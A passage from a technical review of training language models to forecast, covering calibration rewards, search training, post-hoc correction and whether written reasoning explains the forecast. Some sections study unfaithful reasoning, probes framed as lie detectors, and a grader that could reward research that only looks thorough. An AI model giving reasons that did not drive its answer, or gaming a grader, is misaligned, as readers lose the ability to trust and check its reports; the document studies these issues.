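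The experimental evidence is stronger. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached an average accuracy of 60.4% with standard GRPO, 56.5% with RLCR and 60.8% with DCPO. RLCR and DCPO had similar calibration errors, 0.139 and 0.128. RLCR also lost accuracy on programming problems and with two other models.

RLCR fell furthest behind GRPO on hard problems. It was only 0.2 points behind on MATH-500, where most answers were right, but almost 10 points behind on the much harder AIME 2024 (about three of the 30 problems). We would expect this if the bonus for a right answer is too weak at low confidence. In that case, raising $\lambda$ might help as much as separating the rewards, but Ma and colleagues did not compare DCPO with RLCR using a larger bonus.

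Damani and colleagues found that separating the rewards did not help. They took the model trained only on correctness and applied a Brier reward to just its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when everything was trained together with RLCR.

DCPO's calibration reward is also improper. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers in its group. If 70% of answers are right, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which answers are right maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.85 confidence, even though each answer has a 0.70 chance of being right.

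In mathematics, where some rollouts succeed and others fail, the group's share of right answers is a steadier target than a single result. It would help less in forecasting. If every rollout names the same candidate, and that candidate has a 70% chance of winning, the share is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise. On yes-or-no questions, DCPO has nothing to separate, because the forecast probability is the whole answer.

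### Training the search itself

All these models, like Mantic's, read evidence that someone else had chosen, so no reward can teach them to look elsewhere. A model that is being trained to search must write its own queries during each rollout. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy gradient applies to the queries but not to the text that the search tool returns, since the model didn't write that text.

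Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet this way, starting from GLM-4.5-Air. On each forecast date the model can search an archive of news published up to then, open articles and run short programs. It then gives a probability for every possible outcome.

They split its shortfall into two parts. Let $q$ be the best possible forecast from all the news in the archive, $h$ the best possible forecast from what the model actually read, and $p$ the forecast it gave. With the original Brier score, summed over the outcomes $k$, the expected loss compared with the best possible forecast is

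$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sum_k (q_k-h_k)^2}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{\sum_k (h_k-p_k)^2}_{\text{reporting gap}}\Big].$$

In the opening example, the model that changed its forecasts in response to irrelevant evidence had both faults. On the modern scale, missing the relevant evidence (the information gap) worsened its score by 0.08, and changing its forecasts without good reason worsened it by another 0.08. Together they account for the difference between scores of 0.29 and 0.13. A model that ignores the evidence and stays at 0.3 has only the information gap.

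Maximizing the expected score minimizes the sum of the two gaps, provided no later information leaks in, but it doesn't guarantee that both will shrink. In the tariff example, OpenForecaster narrowed its reporting gap while its evidence stayed the same.

AlphaBet trained on 1,028 resolved Polymarket questions. Most appeared on several dates before the event, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks, and the eventual outcome scored every forecast on a question. To test whether the extra dates helped, Ye and colleagues trained another version on one date per question. They also tried a version that carried a notebook from each date to the next. These are the Brier scores on the original scale, from 0 to 2:

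| Model | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Same, with OpenForecaster's training method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per question | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates with notebook | 0.630 | 0.545 |
| AlphaBet, several dates | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high setting) | 0.624 | 0.497 |

On Forecast-Dojo, AlphaBet's accuracy, the share of forecasts whose most probable outcome happened, rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. It almost matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the prediction market's average log score was 0.40 better.

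OpenForecaster's training method, which uses fixed passages, made the model search less. With the same tools before and after training, it went from 12.4 tool calls per forecast to 8.3, and its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo got worse. Learning to forecast from prepared evidence evidently didn't teach the model to gather evidence itself.

Training on several dates helped most for forecasts made long before the event. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead, but by only 0.017 within the last three days. Early on, there is more to find out, and a wrong guess is more likely. The extra dates add no new outcomes, so the 3,965 multi-date tasks contain no more information about how events turn out than the 1,028 one-date tasks. Both versions were trained for the same number of updates, so the one-date version repeated its tasks almost four times as often. Less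 repetition may explain part of the gain.

The notebook didn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because they rewarded each date separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved a later forecast.

### Better evidence or better use of it?

To find out which gap had narrowed, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet had each found. They then gave both sets to four models, which had to forecast without searching.

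| Model making the forecast | No articles | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model forecast better from AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. This is good evidence that AlphaBet had learned to find more useful news, since two of the models had no part in its training. But better articles account for only about a fifth of the total improvement in this test, from 0.702 to 0.628. The other four fifths, about 0.06, came from AlphaBet forecasting better than the untrained model when both read the same articles. Almost half of the total improvement appeared even without any articles, so a large part of what AlphaBet learned was a better starting estimate.

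Evidence matters, even though it contributed little to the gain from training. Forecasts were 0.10 to 0.12 better with the untrained model's articles than with no articles. Either the untrained model had already found most of the helpful evidence, or training didn't lead the model to better searches.

A second experiment shows how a model can improve by searching less. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. The model could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, but it couldn't see the market price. When the price was available, every model they tested moved its forecast close to it, so comparing the models would have measured copying.

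After training, search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, and ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Afifi and colleagues describe this as learning discipline, because the model stopped repeating searches that returned nothing. But the opening example suggests that if most searches return little of use, a model can improve its score by relying on them less, without getting better at finding evidence.

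The final score doesn't show whether the model learned to look for better evidence and reasoning. The trained model was better calibrated than the other models in the comparison, and its Brier score on 265 later questions was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better). But a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.250 and the market scored 0.189, so the model was still not a useful forecaster.

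In one published rollout, from a version of the test that did offer the market price, the trained model forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The forecast date was 11 June, but the model searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign and relied on events from 2018. The filter against later information blocked both pages the model tried to open. Although its research was years out of date, the model's forecast of 20% earned a good Brier score of 0.04 because no meeting took place.

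### Rewarding the research directly

Cases like this are common enough to make outcomes a less effective signal for training a model to research well. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* examines 150 rollouts on 30 Polymarket questions for faults such as exaggerated evidence and unsupported changes of probability. Rollouts with faults predicted the outcome about as often as those without. With so few questions, this may be partly luck, but it shows how slowly a model would learn to research well from outcomes alone.

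The researchers therefore trained their model, DeepForecaster, without using outcomes in the reward. Another language model, GLM-5.2, graded each stage of the research on its searches, its treatment of evidence, its reasoning, its probabilities and its notes. The reward was −1 for made-up facts and similar faults, regardless of the other grades. A good search can still earn a reward if a later mistake or bad luck makes the forecast wrong.

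The researchers prove that a judge's grades reduce the noise in the gradient without changing its average direction, but only if each grade equals the expected final reward at that stage. The training doesn't enforce this condition, so a judge that gives higher grades to thorough-looking research could teach the model to make its research look thorough.

On 126 Polymarket questions, the untrained model's Brier score was 0.221. Letting it summarise its findings and clear its working memory lowered the score to 0.193, and imitation training lowered it to 0.162. Training on the grades then lowered it to 0.147 with PPO, but only to 0.160 with GRPO. On 229 ForecastBench questions, training on the grades made a larger difference. The score after imitation training was 0.192, which PPO lowered to 0.151 and GRPO to 0.176. The main comparison doesn't include a version trained on outcomes with the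 same tools, so it is unclear whether training on the grades improved the research more than a Brier reward would have.

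## Do the forecasts stay calibrated on new questions and tasks?

A proper score rewards a model for honest forecasts on its training questions, but the model may still be miscalibrated on other questions. Suppose 20% of the training questions resolve Yes, and the model learns to forecast 0.20 on average. If 40% of the new questions resolve Yes, and the model can't tell the two sets apart, its forecasts on the new questions will be 0.20 too low on average.

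The easiest test of whether forecasts stay calibrated uses later questions of the same kind, and almost every study of trained forecasters has run it. A harder test changes the source or subject of the questions. *Future-as-Label* trained its model on generated questions and tested it on Metaculus questions, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tested OpenForecaster on questions from news outlets absent from its training data. Both tests changed the source of the questions more than their subject, and neither study, for example, trained a model on politics and tested it on science.

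The effect of training seems to vary by subject. On OpenForecaster's validation questions, training raised accuracy from 22% to 33% on 20 questions about world news but made almost no difference on 67 about sport. These samples are small, and the figures are for accuracy, not calibration.

The hardest test of calibration is to change the task, for example from forecasting events to answering factual questions. Researchers have run this kind of test on OpenForecaster and on models trained with RLCR, a reward that combines correctness with a Brier penalty.

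### How much calibration error is chance?

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster almost never has an ECE of zero, because the frequency of events in each bin varies by chance and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error.

Suppose 965 questions, the number in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules, are spread evenly over ten bins. Each bin then holds about 96 questions. In the bin centred on 0.45, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.45\times0.55/96.5}=0.051$. The average size of a random deviation is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.040. In the bin centred on 0.05 it is only 0.018. Averaging over all ten bins gives

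$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}]\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\sqrt{\frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{N/10}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt N},$$

where $p_b$ is the centre of bin $b$. For 965 questions this is 0.032. With 100 questions it would be 0.10, and getting it down to 0.01 would take 10,000. Using more bins makes it worse, because each holds fewer questions.

The ECE that arises by chance also varies between question sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.008, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have an ECE anywhere from 0.02 to 0.05 on 965 questions. In the comparison of scoring rules, the main runs had an ECE of 0.043 with the log reward and 0.057 with the Brier reward. The difference between the two could be due to chance, but the drop from 0.110 before training is too large for chance to explain.

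Those forecasts were mostly low, so the ECE expected by chance is somewhat smaller than 0.032, because fewer bins are in use and frequencies near 0 vary less. Scoring five forecasts per question does little to reduce it, because all five share one outcome. Anyone with the forecasts can calculate it more precisely by simulating each event with its forecast probability, computing the ECE, and repeating this a thousand times.

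### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If the main problem is miscalibration, adjusting a model's forecasts might be enough, without retraining the model. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every forecast by one number. Dividing by 2, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.1 into 0.25. *Platt scaling* has two numbers, $A$ and $B$, and replaces a forecast with

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Ax+B)}},$$

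where $x$ is the original forecast or its log-odds. The constant $B$ can shift all the forecasts up or down. *Isotonic regression* fits a series of rising steps instead of a smooth curve. Each method learns from past forecasts and outcomes, so each is a very small supervised forecaster. None of them can put two forecasts in a different order, so they leave discrimination essentially unchanged.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction that can change the order of forecasts because it also uses the question. Its Beta–Bernoulli calibrator, a language model with one billion parameters, takes a question and another model's forecast and returns a curve showing how plausible each probability between 0 and 1 is. The curve's mean is the corrected forecast, and the curve's width indicates the calibrator's uncertainty about that number.

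The curve is a mixture of five beta distributions. For a single beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the probability of Yes is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so fitting outcomes by log-likelihood determines only the mean. Beta(30,20) and Beta(3,2) both have a mean of 0.6 and fit any single outcome equally well, though the second is much wider. Dai and colleagues therefore also fitted the curve to human forecasts. For Metaculus they used the spread of forecasts among people, and for Polymarket they used the spread of the price over the market's lifetime.

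They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions from the two platforms and tested it on 1,614 later questions, then on 3,208 from Kalshi, a prediction market absent from the training data. They also tested OpenForecaster and the *Future-as-Label* model, so their results are an outside check on two of the main policy-gradient experiments.

| Forecaster | Brier, later | ECE, later | Brier, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
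|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Same, Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Same, isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Same, Beta–Bernoulli | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |
| *Future-as-Label* model | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| Same, Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
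| Same, isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.054 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| Same, Beta–Bernoulli | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |

On the later questions from familiar platforms, isotonic regression improved the untrained 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score as much as policy-gradient training had. The trained model discriminated slightly better, with an AUC of 0.677 against 0.662, and the Beta–Bernoulli calibrator was slightly better than either, at 0.686. The trained model and the Beta–Bernoulli calibrator both had an ECE of 0.046, against 0.040 for isotonic regression, a difference well within chance.

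The calibrator did nearly as well when it was given only the question and no forecast, with a Brier score of 0.140. Used this way, it is a small supervised forecaster that writes no reasoning, but its score was within 0.003 of that of a model 32 times its size that had been trained to reason about the future. Both models probably relied largely on how often events of various kinds happen.

This comparison favours the corrections, which were trained on data from the same platforms as the test questions. The *Future-as-Label* model was trained on generated news questions, and OpenForecaster mostly on open-ended questions. The human forecasts also helped the calibrator slightly. Without them, its Brier score on the larger model's forecasts was 0.135 instead of 0.133.

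The results changed on Kalshi, which was new to all of them. Platt scaling and isotonic regression left both models with a higher ECE than no correction. The training in *Future-as-Label* also raised ECE, from 0.097 to 0.159. With 3,208 questions, chance alone would produce an ECE of only about 0.02, so it doesn't explain this. OpenForecaster was still better calibrated than its untrained version, but by less than on the later questions. The Beta–Bernoulli calibrator was the best calibrated, but its Brier scores of 0.228 and 0.235 are close to the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%.

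A change in the base rate is a likely cause. After Platt scaling, Qwen3-32B's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 83% of the later questions but only 60% of the Kalshi ones. Forecasts that discriminate so weakly can reach 83% only if one outcome, usually No on these platforms, is much more common. If more of the Kalshi questions resolved Yes, a rule that lowers every forecast would lower them too much. The Beta–Bernoulli calibrator takes the question as input, so it can correct forecasts more for some kinds of question than for others.

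The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites this work as evidence that a calibrator can outperform training a model specifically to forecast. But on familiar platforms, the lead over the *Future-as-Label* model is only 0.004 in Brier score. Nobody has yet published a comparison that uses the same data, model and computing budget. The survey recommends one because researchers may otherwise credit a policy gradient with fixing an error that a simple correction could have fixed.

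Correction can also help models that have already been trained to forecast. The Beta–Bernoulli calibrator improved OpenForecaster's Brier score on the later questions from 0.157 to 0.136, and the *Future-as-Label* model's from 0.137 to 0.132. It can also correct forecasts from a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and its ECE from 0.104 to 0.027.

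### From one task to another

Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLCR on HotpotQA, where it reached an ECE of 0.03, and then tested it on six other sets of questions, including obscure facts (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Test | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, untrained | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.16 |
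| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The average ECE fell by almost half, to 0.21, while training for correctness alone raised it to 0.46. But that is still seven times the ECE on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues call the remaining error high.

The model was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to its 62% on HotpotQA, and worst calibrated on the datasets where its accuracy was furthest from 62%. It was far too confident on SimpleQA. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91% of the time, which leaves little room for overconfidence, so most of its calibration error there must be underconfidence. The untrained model's perfect calibration score on CommonsenseQA was probably a coincidence, because it was highly confident about everything and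 the questions happened to be easy.

This suggests that the model carried over a typical level of confidence from HotpotQA and some ability to adjust it. If it had claimed 62% confidence in every answer, its average ECE over the six tests would have been 0.24, hardly worse than the actual 0.21. The adjustment is clearer in the model's average AUC, which was 0.68 compared with 0.50 for constant confidence, and in its average Brier score, which was 0.21 compared with 0.25.

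The separate classifier that judges the correctness-trained model's answers transferred nearly as well by ECE (0.24) but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.58. On HotpotQA, the two methods had almost equal AUCs (0.69 and 0.66), so the policy gradient's advantage appeared mainly on unfamiliar tasks. Reasoning about uncertainty explains part of this advantage: when Damani and colleagues told the model to skip that reasoning, its average ECE on the six tests rose from 0.21 to 0.26. They also suggest that a single model can use the same internal representations to answer and to judge its answer, but did not test that explanation separately.

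Training with RLCR on mathematics also improved calibration on other tasks, lowering the average ECE on five other tests from 0.45 to 0.25. A version that first imitated written analyses of uncertainty reached 0.18, but its accuracy fell well below the untrained model's. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer, apparently because of its training on mathematics. A short instruction in the prompt not to do this recovered most of the lost accuracy but raised ECE to 0.21.

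*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training on forecasting also improved OpenForecaster's calibration on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond (a harder part of GPQA) and MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning), all without news passages. It suggests that a user could replace any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". All three tests are hard for a model of this size, so learning to be less confident about everything would have improved calibration on each of them. An easy test such as CommonsenseQA would show whether the model had learned more than that.

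### Supervised training against a reward for being right

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026), models kept their calibration better after supervised training than after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That reward is not a proper score of the model's confidence, so the result doesn't count against training with proper scores.

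They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples of each of two tasks: answering multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and judging whether a prompt is safe. They then tested each model on further examples from the same dataset and on a new dataset for the same task. Confidence here means the probability of the answer token, not a number that the model writes. These are averages over the three models and two tasks:

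| Training | Accuracy, same dataset | ECE, same dataset | Accuracy, new dataset | ECE, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 0.209 | 83.0% | 0.156 |
| Supervised | 81.4% | 0.058 | 85.0% | 0.068 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.1% | 0.150 | 87.9% | 0.115 |
| GRPO with their remedy | 83.6% | 0.104 | 89.0% | 0.066 |

Models trained with GRPO were about three points more accurate than those trained with supervised learning, but less well calibrated. GRPO did lower ECE, which Yaldiz and colleagues attribute mostly to higher accuracy. The models still gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1, but more of those answers were right.

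To find the cause, they sampled 64 rollouts per question from the untrained models. In at least 95% of them, the answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. A policy gradient can only reinforce outputs that are sampled, and these samples contained almost no moderate probabilities. The supervised models answered without reasoning first, so any uncertainty still had to show up in the probability of the answer token.

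In a second test, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to the opposite answer. The model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time, again with near certainty. They conclude that the answer token copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely that answer is to be right. This problem arises only when confidence is read from a token after reasoning. Most trained forecasters avoid it by writing their probability as a number, which can vary between rollouts.

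Their remedy trains the reasoning with GRPO and the answer token with a supervised loss. The loss pushes the probability of the answer towards 1 if it is right, and pushes all the options towards equal probabilities if it is wrong. This greatly reduced the overconfidence while keeping most of the accuracy, and calibration on the new datasets was as good as with supervised training.

The remedy's loss is not proper either. With $K$ options and a chance $q$ that the answer is right, the lowest expected loss comes from giving that answer a probability of

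$$q+\frac{1-q}{K}.$$

For a yes-or-no question with a 70% chance of a right answer, this is 0.85. Always training towards the right option would lower it to 0.70. But after a wrong answer, that could also make the final token contradict the reasoning, which Yaldiz and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Agents that predict their own failure

Hathidara's agents forecast at each step of the household game ALFWorld whether they will succeed. On new tasks from that game, all four versions of the reward lowered ECE from 0.419 to 0.115 or less, while a control that rewarded only the format had an ECE of 0.429.

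Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate, the 5.7% of steps that belong to successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always predicting 5.7% would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, so the weakest was no better than that constant forecast.

The agents also learned to recognise earlier which tasks they tend to fail, but not which attempts were going wrong. Training raised the AUC in the first three steps of an attempt from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks. This showed no clear gain, with an AUC of 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after.

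In a second experiment with another text game, TextWorld, the agent did get better at telling attempts at the same task apart in their first few steps. Hathidara retrained the agent for that game, so the result shows that the method can work in both environments, but not that calibration learned in one carries over to the other.

Hathidara also compared policy-gradient methods on recorded sessions from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The reward favored putting confidences in the right order and included a bonus for keeping them near 50%. Over two runs each, RLOO reached AUCs of 0.80 and 0.88, and GRPO reached 0.61 and 0.68. PPO stayed at 0.50 because the model never learned to write its confidence in a readable form.

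This is weak evidence against GRPO. GRPO reached 0.85 in the same environment when the ranking reward had more weight and there was no bonus for staying near 50%, so the bonus or the weights may explain its low scores. A simple predictor that used only the step number and the output length reached 0.80, as high as one of the RLOO runs. A ranking reward depends only on the order of the confidences, so it did not reward calibration for any of these methods. Bereket and Leskovec's comparison of the same methods used proper scores, so it is better evidence about calibration.

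## Does the written reasoning still explain the forecast?

Calibration describes a large set of forecasts, but people usually have to decide whether to trust one. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month, and its reasoning cites a report that inflation has fallen. A reader who knows that the statistics office has since corrected the report will want to lower the number, which only makes sense if the report influenced the forecast. If the model would have given 80% without the report, the reasoning misleads the reader. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

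A proper scoring rule does not encourage faithful reasoning. The reward depends only on the final probability, so training makes any text that comes before a probability that scores well more likely, including arguments that had no effect on it.

In their study of GRPO, Bereket and Leskovec trained models that gave calibrated forecasts for genes not seen in training. They caution that these forecasts "do not necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty" in the text, though they did not examine the reasoning itself. Their synthetic experiment, which used a table of numbers in place of the language model, shows that calibration is possible without any reasoning.

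### Forecasts during football games

Training can also damage reasoning that previously made sense. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast win probabilities during American football games. Training failed when they rewarded forecasts according to the actual result. They say this happened because a single result is a noisy target and because the policy gradient corrupted the model's reasoning.

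Noise in the results affects the written reasoning. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning, and two rollouts forecast 0.6 and 0.8. Both are off by 0.1, so they have the same expected Brier score. But the 0.8 rollout gets an advantage of +0.06 if the team wins and −0.14 if it loses. These average to zero over many games (0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14), yet each update makes all the words of one rollout more likely and all the words of the other less likely, even though the two forecasts are equally good. All the plays in a game also share one result, so an upset repeatedly penalises sensible forecasts.

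Singh and colleagues first replaced the result with a win rate estimated from past games in a similar state. If teams in this position won 70% of the time, the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 are equally far from the target and get equal rewards, so the update doesn't change either. The best forecast is still the true probability if the win rate is accurate. With 100 independent past cases, a win rate near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, while a single result has a standard deviation of 0.46. Including less similar states would reduce the noise further but mix situations with different probabilities. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that some estimation noise remains whenever states are grouped by similarity.

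The other remedy keeps the gradient off the reasoning. One way is direct prediction, in which the model writes only the number. The other is a gradient mask, which lets the model reason but leaves the reasoning tokens out of the update:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t m_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid x,o_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $o_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $m_t$ is 0 for reasoning and 1 for the forecast. The mask drops the reasoning term from the two-term gradient for a model that reasons. After any given piece of reasoning, the honest forecast still has the best expected reward under the scoring rule. But the mask prevents only direct reinforcement of the reasoning. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the forecast, so training on the forecast can still change the reasoning.

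With direct prediction, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model that was not trained for the task, but its Brier score was the same as the frontier model's. If the two scores are really equal, Murphy's decomposition implies that the frontier model made up for its worse calibration by telling strong positions from weak ones slightly better.

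A table-based estimator reached the same Brier score. This is unsurprising, because the reward was a win rate from past games, and a model trained to match that rate can learn little beyond it. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining lead to live information that the other forecasters did not have. The language model had learned to reproduce a good supervised forecaster. That is useful for football, where similar situations recur constantly, but a runoff election has no large set of nearly identical past cases.

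The calibration result comes from direct prediction, which produces no reasoning to check, so the masked version is more relevant here. Singh and colleagues report that its forecasts still followed from its reasoning, whereas ordinary training on the whole text destroyed this connection. Noisy rewards don't always do this much damage. Turtel and colleagues trained on single outcomes and got usable forecasts, although some of their early models produced garbled text that they had to penalise.

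### What a forecaster represents but does not state

Fluent reasoning that has little to do with the forecast is harder to detect than garbled reasoning, because a reader sees only the text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The paper mainly studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis trained by reinforcement learning to answer open-ended forecasting questions. Some of the researchers work at Eternis and the others at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose automated research platform ran the experiments, so both companies benefit from a good result.

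They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the activations and estimate the chance that the model's answer will turn out to be right. The forecasting model itself stays unchanged. A probe is thus another supervised forecaster, fitted to whether the model's past answers were correct. Sarfati and colleagues also tried probes on two general models from the GLM family:

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUC, stated | AUC, probe |
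|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Eternis-Forecaster was overconfident, mostly when its stated confidence was high. When its stated confidence was 93%, its answer was right only 70% of the time. The probe halved the calibration error. It was also better calibrated on questions from two other news sources, although its expected calibration error on one of them, Al Jazeera, was still 0.140.

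Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence is more a failure of reporting than of self-knowledge. For Eternis-Forecaster, the table supports this only weakly. The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the probe may only have learned to correct 93% to 70%, which isotonic regression can learn from the stated numbers alone. Sarfati and colleagues did compare the two methods on mathematics problems, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence, and isotonic regression had the lower ECE (0.125, against 0.143 for the probe).

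The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe had a much better AUC than the model's stated confidence. Excluding rollouts whose reasoning had already revealed a probability still left a gap of 0.11. The model evidently represented something about its chances of being right that it didn't include in its stated confidence. A similar check on GLM-4.7-Flash left a gap of 0.055, which could be due to chance.

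### Removing articles and adding false ones

Sarfati and colleagues tested faithfulness directly by removing one news article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts and comparing the new forecasts and reasoning with the originals. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between rollouts on the same prompt. Overall, the size of the change in the forecast correlated only weakly with the size of the change in the text (rank correlation 0.22).

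The 23% is a rough figure, partly because each probability was an average over only three rollouts. If single rollouts on one prompt typically vary by 0.05, about 22% of removals would pass the threshold by chance, and 35% actually passed. Some of the 107 cases may therefore be random shifts unrelated to the missing article. The measure of change in the reasoning compares words and characters, so it could also miss a small edit that reverses an argument, such as "likely" becoming "unlikely".

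The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases. Sarfati and colleagues present this as evidence that a probe can serve as a lie detector. But the probe reads activations from the model's own rollouts, so its output could track a random shift in the forecast as well as one caused by the missing article. The term "lie detector" also implies an intention to deceive, which the experiment didn't test.

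The reasoning was much more informative in a test with false articles. Claude Sonnet wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. On 81% of the questions, Eternis-Forecaster's forecast moved with the false article and its reasoning mentioned the article. On another 15%, the reasoning mentioned the article but the forecast did not move with it. The forecast moved without any mention of the article on only 12 questions, or 2.5%. The reasoning therefore usually showed which article had misled the model, and a reader who checked the cited sources could have caught most of these errors.

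### Forecasts made before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer immediately by giving it an empty reasoning section. On 67% of 302 test questions, its immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. Its confidence was also similar with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and when the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time.

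For most questions, the answer was largely settled before the model wrote out its reasoning. A long argument for a forecast is therefore poor evidence that the model weighed the alternatives. The reasoning may still be faithful, since an expert can also see an answer at once and then explain it correctly. But it may waste computing time. A simple classifier that let the model skip its reasoning on settled questions cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

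These results can be reconciled with those of Yaldiz and colleagues, who replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite answer and found that the model almost always switched. A model may follow whatever reasoning precedes its answer, while the reasoning it writes for itself usually leads to the answer it would have given anyway.

Sarfati and colleagues tested faithfulness only after the forecasting training. They didn't run the same test on Qwen3-8B, the model Eternis started from, so their results don't show whether the training made the reasoning less faithful. Repeating the article removals on both models, with more rollouts per prompt, would help show whether it did.

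### Does a mask give up too much?

One objection to a gradient mask is that it stops the model from learning to reason better, which is the main reason to use a policy gradient. There was little to lose in the football study, because a table with no reasoning forecast as well as the language model. Reasoning added 1.9 points for Eternis-Forecaster 32B, which also suggests that the loss might be small when the model doesn't have to choose the articles itself.

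However, that figure measures what reasoning adds when the model answers, not what the model gained from being trained on its reasoning. The two can differ because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the immediate answers, so training on good arguments may have improved the immediate answers too. Measuring how much a mask worsens forecasts would require training two copies of a model on the same resolved questions, one with the mask and one without.

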